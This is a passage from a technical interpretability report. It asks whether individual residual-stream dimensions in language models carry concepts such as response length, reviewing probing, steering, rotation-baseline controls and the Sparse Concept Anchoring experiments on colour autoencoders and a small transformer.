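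Interventions need the same comparisons. We would move the residual-stream vector an equal distance along the candidate axis, the fitted direction and the best axis from several rotations, and measure output length and text quality each time. If the candidate changes length no more than the best rotated axis does, it is just one of many directions that can be used to control length.

A comparison direction can also come from the model's weights. A token's row in the unembedding matrix is the direction that raises its logit, so the row for the end-of-response token is an obvious direction to compare with any single dimension. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports that, across 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the differences between prompts were organised around the unembedding direction of the token the model was about to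 predict. This direction was nearly perpendicular to those along which the vectors varied most, so a search for high variance would tend to miss it. It also changes with the predicted token, so no fixed dimension could replace it. Guda calls it a "privileged anchor", using the word differently from this report.

### Length along a direction

The main evidence that response length can be read from a direction comes from Merzouk and colleagues. They trained one probe to predict total length from the end of the prompt and another to predict the number of remaining tokens at every position. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B on seven datasets. In two of the datasets, the model has to count up or down, which fixes the length in advance. The others contain mathematics, general questions and reasoning problems.

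The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama. The constant guess is the dataset's median, and the countdown takes the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracts one per token.

| Dataset | Total: constant guess | Total: probe | Remaining: constant guess | Remaining: countdown | Remaining: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down | 150.2 | 5.3 | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Counting up | 150.2 | 29.7 | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
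| GSM8K | 58.7 | 42.3 | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 166.3 | 115.3 | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 204.2 | 117.2 | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 212.2 | 141.7 | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probes beat the constant guess for every model and dataset tested. On GSM8K, ten sampled answers to the same prompt differed by about 35 tokens on average, so no method that sees only the prompt could get close to zero error. The probe closed 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and that limit. However, a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved half of the probe's improvement. This means much of the signal reflects the kind of question asked.

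Probes transferred unevenly between datasets. Those trained on natural-language data beat the new dataset's constant guess in 29 of 44 tests, but those trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28, both from counting up to counting down. In Llama, the probe trained on OpenThoughts transferred to both counting tasks and MMLU-Pro, but on GSM8K its error was 107.9 tokens, against 70.2 for the constant guess. If a single direction measured length in every dataset, the probes should have transferred better, although a probe can also transfer badly because it learned a shortcut specific to its training set.

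A test on Qwen3-4B shows how hard it is to tell what such a direction represents. When the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of a solution, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, whereas it fell by 0.7 at other tokens in similar positions. The model's internal state may have changed to reflect the extra work ahead. But the comparison tokens were different words, so the probe might be responding to "Wait" itself.

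Merzouk and colleagues also added the layer-24 part of the Llama probe to the residual stream while the model answered GSM8K questions. As they raised the strength from −8 to +8, the average response grew steadily from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without the edit. The text remained fairly natural, as measured by the unedited model's probabilities. The same method mostly failed at layers 8 and 16. They chose layer 24 and the strength range after seeing the results for all three layers. They also had no random-direction control, so the effect may not be specific to this direction.

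None of these tests concerns a single dimension. The probe takes the vectors from all layers at once, about 135,000 inputs for Llama. The steering also doesn't require any dimension to be special. If the layer-24 direction were spread like a random one, a push of strength 8 would move no dimension by more than about 0.5. Anyone who refits the probe with the published code could calculate the largest share for each layer and run the rotation test on the same vectors.

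In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also predicted response length before the response began, in four chat models of 7–8 billion parameters and their base versions. Their probes were small neural networks, which could detect patterns more complicated than a single direction. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85 on held-out prompts from the same dataset and 0.57 on a different dataset. For the base model, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.29. Predictions from the middle layers were the most accurate, whereas the early attention outputs that Moon and colleagues examined were most informative about the number of tokens already written. Dong and colleagues did not test single dimensions or interventions.

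### The case for reading raw dimensions

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), researchers at Amazon Web Services, make the most ambitious claim for the standard basis in *The Signs Were Always There*. They argue that a concept is a set of dimensions with a characteristic pattern of positive and negative signs. Their method, Bag of Dims, needs no training because it only counts how many signs match the pattern.

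To build the patterns, they fed every token in the vocabulary to the model separately, after the usual start-of-text marker, and recorded the sign of every dimension. They then took 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, with 50 example words each. If a dimension is positive for a fraction $p^+$ of the category's words and a fraction $p^-$ of all other tokens, its score is

$$\mathrm{Score} = \frac{1 + |p^+ - p^-|}{2}.$$

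Guessing scores 0.5. A dimension positive for 90% of animal words and 15% of other tokens scores 0.875, which is about what the best dimension scored for an average category. The table compares this average score with the best dimension's score for random sets of 50 tokens (the 95th percentile of 100 sets) and with the full pattern's score on the same scale.

| Model | Best dimension | Best dimension, random words | Full pattern | Best dimension, earlier version |
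|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.877 | 0.631 | 0.999 | 0.772 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.874 | 0.646 | 1.000 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.871 | 0.648 | 0.999 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.998 | 0.844 |

The random sets went through the same search over all dimensions, so luck in picking the best of thousands can't explain the difference. Untrained models scored 0.60–0.68. On Gemma, the sign patterns detected held-out words slightly better than the best single feature of a trained sparse autoencoder (0.990 against 0.971).

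The last column comes from an earlier version of Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, which used tokens without the start marker. Omitting the marker in Gemma reduced the number of detectable categories from 175 to 137, so how readable a dimension looks depends partly on how the researcher presents the words. The earlier version also found that the dimensions for a category barely overlapped between layers (4% on average, as a share of the dimensions selected in either layer). Although the residual stream is a running sum, a dimension selected for "animal" in one layer would usually not qualify in another.

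These categories are properties of isolated words, so the method cannot directly look for a dimension that carries response length. The patterns did carry over to running text, with scores of 0.82–0.96, but 42% of dimensions changed sign there, mostly ones with small values.

### Hundreds of dimensions at a time

The interventions are evidence against control by a single dimension. Nalagatla and colleagues reversed the signs of a concept's dimensions near the model's output and measured the logits of words such as animal names. These fell by roughly 5 to 24 points for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and concept. Reversing another concept's dimensions, except those the two concepts shared, had little effect. But the logits dropped only once they reversed more than about 200 to 500 dimensions, and they state that reversing one dimension or a small group does nothing.

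Forcing the same dimensions to their expected signs left the logits almost unchanged, but most of them already had the expected sign, so this edit changed the vector much less than the reversal did. The paper treats the result as proof that the sign matters and the size doesn't, but the smaller edit makes it weaker evidence for that conclusion.

The threshold of 200–500 is also roughly what we would expect if the concept had no relation to the axes. If it lies along a random direction and we reverse the dimensions with the largest entries first, the signal reaches zero once the reversed dimensions hold half of the direction's squared length. This takes about 320 dimensions in a model with 2,560, 500 in one with 4,096 and 630 in one with 5,120, the three sizes in the study. The match is loose, because this calculation predicts a gradual decline, while Nalagatla and colleagues describe an effect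 that switches on. Still, we can't conclude from the number of dimensions alone that the concept is tied to the standard basis.

Nalagatla and colleagues also found that how well a dimension detected a concept was almost unrelated to how much it raised the logits of the concept's words, with a rank correlation of 0.01–0.11. To make a model write about a chosen concept, they selected dimensions by their effect on the logits and pushed 150–300 inputs of the attention output matrix in each of many layers. This produced fluent text about the concept in 60–77% of trials. An anchor would need to be a single dimension that both detects a concept and raises its words' logits, and their results suggest that this is uncommon for word categories.

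### The missing rotation

Nalagatla and colleagues report controls with shuffled signs, random word sets, untrained weights and unrelated dimensions, but no search in a rotated basis. That search is the most important control for a claim about axes, because several of their results would probably also hold in a rotated basis.

Take their finding that signs alone preserve much of the model's next-token prediction. When they set every entry of the final vector to +1 or −1, the model's original top choice stayed among the top five in 56–94% of cases. After a random rotation, the entries of a residual-stream vector look roughly Gaussian, as Elhage and colleagues showed with kurtosis. The cosine between a Gaussian vector and its own signs is

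$$\frac{\text{mean of } |x_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80.$$

The signs of the vector's components also preserve most of its direction in an arbitrary basis. If we rotated the unembedding to match, many predictions should survive. Shuffling the signs across dimensions reduced accuracy to zero, but shuffling breaks the match between the vector and the unembedding, which would ruin the prediction in any basis.

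The fraction of dimensions in which two vectors have matching signs depends on the angle between them. If the angle is $\theta$ degrees, their signs differ in an average of $\theta/180$ of the dimensions after a random rotation, so vectors 60 degrees apart differ in a third of their signs on average. Related words whose vectors point in similar directions will therefore have similar signs, whether or not the individual dimensions are meaningful.

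The paper's own test on a toy model of superposition supports this. The model computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $R$ is a rotation, replacing $W$ with $RW$ leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so the model's output doesn't depend on the choice of axes for the hidden vector $Wx$. Counting signs still identified 88–100% of the features the model represented, even though two to four features shared each dimension on average. Success with signs therefore doesn't require each concept to have its own axis.

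Nalagatla and colleagues also trained probes on the full vectors and found that the signs of the weights mostly agreed with the signs of the individual dimensions. They took this as evidence that the probe combined votes from individual dimensions and had not learned a rotation. But a weighted vote over several hundred dimensions is itself a direction, far from every axis. We would also expect the signs to mostly agree in any basis whose dimensions are nearly uncorrelated.

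The best-dimension scores after a rotation are harder to predict. A dimension that is positive for half the vocabulary can't score above 0.75, even if it is positive for every word in the category. To reach 0.875, it must be positive for at most a quarter of other tokens, or for at least three quarters. High scores therefore depend on dimensions whose average is well away from zero, and a rotation changes how those averages are distributed. The best rotated dimensions might score 0.70, which would be strong evidence that training places word categories near the axes, or 0.85, which would leave little evidence that it does.

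### Where a single unit misleads

Doubts about interpreting single units predate transformers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared individual units in the upper layers of image networks with random combinations of those units. They found no difference using several methods of analysis, and concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning. If a random direction also seems to respond to "white flowers", finding a unit that does is no evidence that the unit is special.

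Later work on image networks disagreed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable units in both image classifiers and image generators, and supports this with experiments that manipulate them. But these results provide little evidence about residual-stream dimensions, because units in these networks, like MLP neurons, typically pass through a nonlinearity one at a time, and residual-stream dimensions do not.

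*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a different error, which arises because a unit's apparent meaning depends on the dataset. A neuron in BERT's final layer seemed to encode a single, simple concept when examined on one dataset. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) summarises the result as the apparent concepts being entirely unrelated across datasets. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* therefore distinguishes directions that match a concept within a dataset from those that match it globally.

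This could happen with length. Suppose dimension $i$ equals 0.3 times length plus 0.95 times formality. In a dataset of business letters that are all equally formal, it predicts length perfectly. In a set of 50-word messages it tracks formality, and someone who studied only those messages would call it a formality dimension. A rotation test on the letters alone would not reveal the problem, because the dimension does predict length there. We need to test the same dimension on datasets that were not used to choose it, as Merzouk and colleagues did with their direction.

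### A successful swap can mislead too

Intervening on a dimension can change behaviour that the dimension doesn't affect in normal use. Suppose two dimensions are both 0.7 before long responses and −0.7 before short ones, and later layers use only their difference, $x_1 - x_2$, shortening the response when it is negative. In normal use the difference is always zero, so neither dimension affects length, but lowering $x_1$ alone makes the difference negative and shortens the response.

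We run the long prompt and replace $x_1$ with its value from the short prompt. The difference becomes −1.4 and the response gets shorter, because the edit creates a combination of values that the model never produces by itself. If we swap both dimensions, the difference stays at zero and the response length doesn't change. Dimension 1 still appears to pass the tests of reading and control, since it predicts length and swapping it alone changes length in the predicted direction.

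Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this problem in 2023 for swaps along directions and larger subspaces. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the proposed definition of an illusion would also count sensible explanations as illusions, and that the illusions seen in practice resulted from how the experiments were trained and evaluated. The example partly supports both sides. Later layers do use dimension 1, so it isn't irrelevant, but it doesn't normally determine the length of this model's responses.

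One check is to swap progressively larger groups of dimensions that include the candidate. If the candidate carries length in normal use, the effect should persist or grow as the swap includes more of the short prompt's state. If the effect shrinks, the first swap probably relied on a mismatch between the candidate's new value and the rest of the state. The rotation test can't rule this out, because an edit along a random direction can also create a mismatch.

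### Concepts that need several dimensions

A concept may need several dimensions because it lies along one direction spread over many of them. The Bag of Dims results can be read this way. The best single dimension scored about 0.87 and the full pattern almost 1, but one weighted sum of the dimensions would still be enough to measure the concept.

Other concepts may not fit on a single direction. For example, a model could store the day of the week as a point on a unit circle, with Monday at the far right. Tuesday and Sunday would then both have a horizontal coordinate of 0.62, and only the vertical coordinate would distinguish them. A model could store a token count in the same way, as an angle that makes one turn over the longest possible response. Each of the two dimensions would rise and fall as the model wrote, so a regression on either one could miss much of the information, even though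 the two together give the exact count.

Dong and colleagues varied the number of hidden units in their probes from 1 to 1,024. Performance on length and the number of reasoning steps levelled off at around 16 units. Because a probe with one hidden unit can use only a single direction, this could mean that length occupies several directions. But extra units also let a probe fit a nonlinear relationship along a single direction, for instance if the signal rises steeply for short answers and slowly for long ones. Comparing these probes with a flexible curve fitted to one direction would distinguish the two explanations.

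For any candidate, we can also measure how quickly prediction improves as we add dimensions. In the earlier example with an $R^2$ of 0.90, the ten largest dimensions of a random direction would together reach about 0.20, and the 100 largest about 0.60. A probe that predicts length well from 100 of 4,096 dimensions may therefore look sparse even if length has no connection to the axes. To get the right curve for comparison, we can repeat the selection in rotated bases. Only a faster rise in the standard basis would show that length is concentrated in a few dimensions.

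## Training a concept onto a chosen dimension

In every model discussed so far, researchers had to look for a concept's dimension after training. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Sandy Fraser and Patryk Wielopolski instead chose a dimension first, trained small networks to represent the colour red on it, and then removed that dimension. Because they knew the location in advance, their results show what a cleanly anchored concept looks like and how much extra work it takes to make a whole dimension represent only one concept.

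The networks are autoencoders that take colours as input instead of text. Each colour is written as three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue, so pure red is (1, 0, 0). An encoder turns the colour into a vector of four or five entries, and a decoder rebuilds the colour from that vector. The networks have no residual stream, and this vector is the nearest equivalent because the decoder receives nothing else.

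### The training terms

Fraser and Wielopolski train the network mainly to keep the reconstruction error low, measured as the mean squared difference between the three input values and the three output values. They add one constraint and two penalties.

The constraint is on length. The network divides the encoder's output $z$ by its own length, so that the decoder receives

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

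A colour with a value of 1 on dimension 1 must therefore have 0 on all the others.

The first penalty pushes colours apart. For a batch of $B$ colours it is

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(\hat z_i\cdot\hat z_j)^{100}.$$

Because the exponent is large, only pairs of near-duplicate vectors contribute much to the sum. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contribute 0.37, while two with a similarity of 0.9 contribute 0.00003.

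The second penalty is the anchor, which applies only to examples labelled "red". It is $1-\hat z\cdot v$, where $v$ is the chosen direction. With $v = (1,0,0,0)$, the penalty is $1-\hat z_1$, so it falls to zero when a labelled colour lies exactly on dimension 1.

The labels are few and noisy. Each time a colour comes up in training, it receives the label with probability

$$p = 0.08\left[r\left(1-\tfrac{g+b}{2}\right)\right]^8.$$

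Pure red gets the label 8% of the time, orange about 0.8% of the time and cyan never. A typical run had 83 labels among 96,064 training examples, or about 0.09%. But the examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times, and pure red was labelled about 15 times. We can therefore infer little from the 0.09% figure about how many labels a concept in ordinary text would need.

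The strengths of the penalties also changed on a schedule during training. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed strengths that worked well.

### Projecting out red

The first intervention, called suppression, is a form of directional ablation. It sets the first entry of $\hat z$ to zero and leaves the weights unchanged.

The error should grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red. The edit moves the colour's vector by a distance of $\hat z_1$, its cosine similarity to the anchor. If the decoder is roughly linear, the output moves by a proportional distance, so the squared error is proportional to $\hat z_1^2$. To test this, Fraser and Wielopolski defined a separate measure of how similar two colours are. For bright, fully saturated colours, it falls steadily from 1 at red to 0 a quarter of the way round the colour wheel. Orange has a similarity of 0.67, so its error should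 rise by $0.67^2 \approx 0.44$ times as much as red's. Red's error rose by 0.284, so orange's should rise by about 0.13, and the measured increase was 0.154. Across all test colours, squared similarity explained 99% of the variation in error.

That figure comes from one of 60 training runs, the most selective of the four with the best trade-offs. The average over all 60 was 95%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky run.

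Suppression changes less than ablating a dimension does. The paper's main formula would remove both positive and negative values of $\hat z_1$, but the code in the notebook *Experiment 2.1* acts only when $\hat z_1$ is above zero. It leaves any colour on the negative half of dimension 1 unchanged, whatever the dimension represents there.

### Why cyan disappeared too

The second intervention permanently removes the whole of dimension 1 by zeroing the encoder weights and bias that write it and the decoder weights that read it. The notebook *Experiment 2.4.1* gives the increase in error for twelve colours around the colour wheel, all in the same four-dimensional model. Without an edit, none of these colours had an error above about 0.001.

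| Colour | Position on the wheel (degrees) | Suppression | Dimension zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0.284 | 0.333 |
| Orange | 30 | 0.154 | 0.137 |
| Yellow | 60 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Lime | 90 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Green | 120 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Teal | 150 | 0.000 | 0.140 |
| Cyan | 180 | 0.000 | 0.341 |
| Azure | 210 | 0.000 | 0.153 |
| Blue | 240 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Purple | 270 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
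| Magenta | 300 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Pink | 330 | 0.158 | 0.148 |

Zeroing dimension 1 damaged cyan as badly as red, and cyan's neighbours as badly as red's. The anchor had pulled red to +1, but no loss term kept other colours away from −1, and the network placed cyan, the opposite of red, at that end. The dimension had become a scale from red to cyan, which the notebook *Experiment 2.8* describes as warmth.

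This model also had a training term that used about 108 further labels to pull vivid colours towards the first two dimensions. That term wasn't responsible for the increase in cyan's error, because zeroing dimension 1 still raised cyan's error by 0.25 in a model where red was the only anchored concept.

So a concept can align exactly with a dimension even when the dimension as a whole carries something broader. Someone who tested only positive values of this dimension would have called it a red dimension. The same could happen with length if, for example, high values of a dimension went with long answers and low values with code.

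Zeroing the weights also brings back the rescaling problem, because the network normalises the vector after the edit. If red has a value of 0.999 on dimension 1, normalising makes the remaining entries about 22 times larger, and the decoder receives a full-length vector whose direction depends on entries that were tiny before the edit.

Fraser and Wielopolski expected an error of 1/3 for red in this case, the average error if the output were a random colour. The measured error of 0.333 matches this, but it is weak evidence that the output is random. A single network turns red into one particular colour, and black, yellow and magenta each differ from red by exactly 1/3.

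### Reserving the dimension

*Experiment 2.8* added a penalty to keep other colours away from the point opposite red, but this did not fix the problem. Nothing remained opposite red, but pinks, greys and greens moved to the positive half instead. Zeroing the dimension raised the median error from 0.00001 to 0.044 and damaged yellow, magenta and many mid-tones.

The next attempt, *Experiment 2.9*, added a fifth dimension and an extra nonlinear layer in both the encoder and the decoder. It also kept greyish colours off the first two dimensions. This time most of the damage was near red. The notebook's explanation is that the earlier network was too small to satisfy all the constraints.

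A four-dimensional network could not have lost a whole dimension and kept every other colour intact, whatever penalties it was trained with. A colour has three independent values, and so does a unit vector with four entries, because its length is fixed. Deleting one entry and normalising again leaves only two independent values, which is too few to distinguish all the colours that aren't red. A unit vector with five entries would still have three after the deletion.

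The final version in the paper has five dimensions and applies two repelling penalties to every example, without needing labels. The first, $\hat z_1^2$, pushes colours off the dimension from both sides. The second, $\max(0,-\hat z_1)$, adds a push away from the negative half. Both are strong early in training, to clear the dimension, and then fade so that the anchor can pull red into it.

In the selected network, zeroing dimension 1 raised red's error by 0.34 and left cyan, lime, purple, black, grey and white unchanged to two decimal places. The cube of a colour's similarity to red now explained 98% of the variation in error. But over 60 runs it explained 86% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so many networks were much less selective than the one shown. Fraser has since reported on a Manifund funding page, *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*,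 that this variation between runs goes away if the deletion redirects red to a chosen target.

Fraser and Wielopolski call the removal complete, but they measured only what the existing decoder can recover. They did not train a new decoder or a probe on the remaining dimensions. They also note that red inputs might still be detectable because they produce unusually small vectors before normalisation.

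The method also works for a concept that needs two dimensions. Another experiment confined vivid colours to dimensions 1 and 2, where the hues formed a circle, and then zeroed both dimensions. Errors for red, lime, cyan and purple rose by 0.16–0.33, while black, grey and white were unaffected.

### A small transformer

A transformer can represent red in many more places than an autoencoder with a four-entry vector, where its location is bound to be obvious. In 2026, Fraser applied the method to a transformer with 64 residual-stream dimensions that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". The vocabulary has 216 colours, and the model answers almost perfectly on pairs it has never seen. Its design, based on nGPT, keeps every residual-stream vector at unit length.

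Fraser first looked at this model without an anchor. A linear probe could recover a colour's red, green and blue values from its whole vector, even for colours not used to fit the probe. But the colour vectors were nearly perpendicular to every dimension, so there was no sign of a dimension for red.

This is what we would expect if the axes had no special role. A random unit vector with 64 entries has entries with a typical size of 1/8, so it typically lies about 83 degrees from each axis. But Fraser's plot only shows alignment with dimension 1, averaged over layers and training runs, although it also marks the full spread of values. If red had aligned with dimension 40 in one run and dimension 7 in another, the plot would not show it. A stricter test would search all 64 dimensions in each run and repeat the search in rotated bases. The model's design also differs from that of the models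 in which other researchers found outlier dimensions, so the result may not apply to them.

Fraser then anchored red to dimension 1 in six experiments, with the hypotheses fixed in advance. The label applied to a whole equation, without saying which token was red, and about 0.12% of the training lines had one. Three problems came up:

- With only the anchor term, all the colours drifted towards dimension 1. Adding the penalty that repels every vector from the dimension restored the separation.
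- The anchor pulled on every position in a labelled equation, including "+" and "=". When the first colour was red, the vectors at all the other positions pointed towards the anchor too.
- Restricting the pull to the first colour solved this, but in ordinary text nobody knows in advance which token holds the concept.

To address the last problem, Fraser replaced the average over positions with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on the positions already closest to the anchor. With a sharpness setting of 5, a position at distance 0.2 from the anchor gets about 55 times the weight of one at distance 1. The pull then fell on the red token automatically, whether the token came first or second in the equation. The share of exactly correct answers stayed within 0.02 of the unanchored model's.

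This shows that a concept can be placed on a residual-stream dimension and read from it with little loss in task performance. It doesn't yet establish an anchor in the sense used here, because Fraser's updates on Manifund report no intervention on the transformer. The autoencoder's decoder had to use dimension 1, since a red vector was almost zero everywhere else. Later layers of the transformer don't have to use the chosen dimension. If red's vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the axis, for instance, 36% of its squared length lies on the other 63 dimensions, and attention can also bring in information about red from other positions. Training might therefore produce a readable copy of red that the model's answers don't depend on.

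These models would be useful for checking search methods even before that question is settled. Because we know which dimension the concept was trained onto, a regression on single dimensions or a rotation test should pick out dimension 1 in the anchored models and find nothing comparable in the unanchored ones. I would trust a null result for length in a large model more if the same method had passed this test.

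### Language and length

All of these results concern colours, in networks far smaller than any language model people use. Fraser trained the transformer design on natural language without anchoring any concept, and found that it performed well. The project's code repository, *SCA2*, lists small language models and fine-tuned large ones as later milestones. Sycophancy is the leading target, planned to follow sentiment, formality and refusal, and response length is not listed.

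According to the Manifund page, the method's advantage is that one can use the geometry to bound an edit's side effects before making it. This is true of the vector, because suppression moves it by exactly $\hat z_1$, so an input with no component on dimension 1 cannot change. The claim holds less well for the output. Red's error was 0.284, above the 0.25 predicted for a decoder that falls back to grey, and the remaining layers of a language model are far harder to predict than a small decoder.

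Answer length would be harder to label than the concept red. The labels should come from long and short answers to the same questions, because otherwise the anchored dimension might encode other features that essays share. The pull should also apply only at the end of the prompt, so that the dimension doesn't simply encode the number of tokens so far.

A model may also represent one concept in two separate ways. Fraser trained a transformer on colour names and numerical colour codes but never mixed the two in one equation. The transformer learned both tasks and represented the same colours differently in each. A model could likewise represent length one way when told to write 500 words and another way when asked a question that calls for a long answer. Anchoring the first representation to a chosen dimension would then leave the second wherever training put it.
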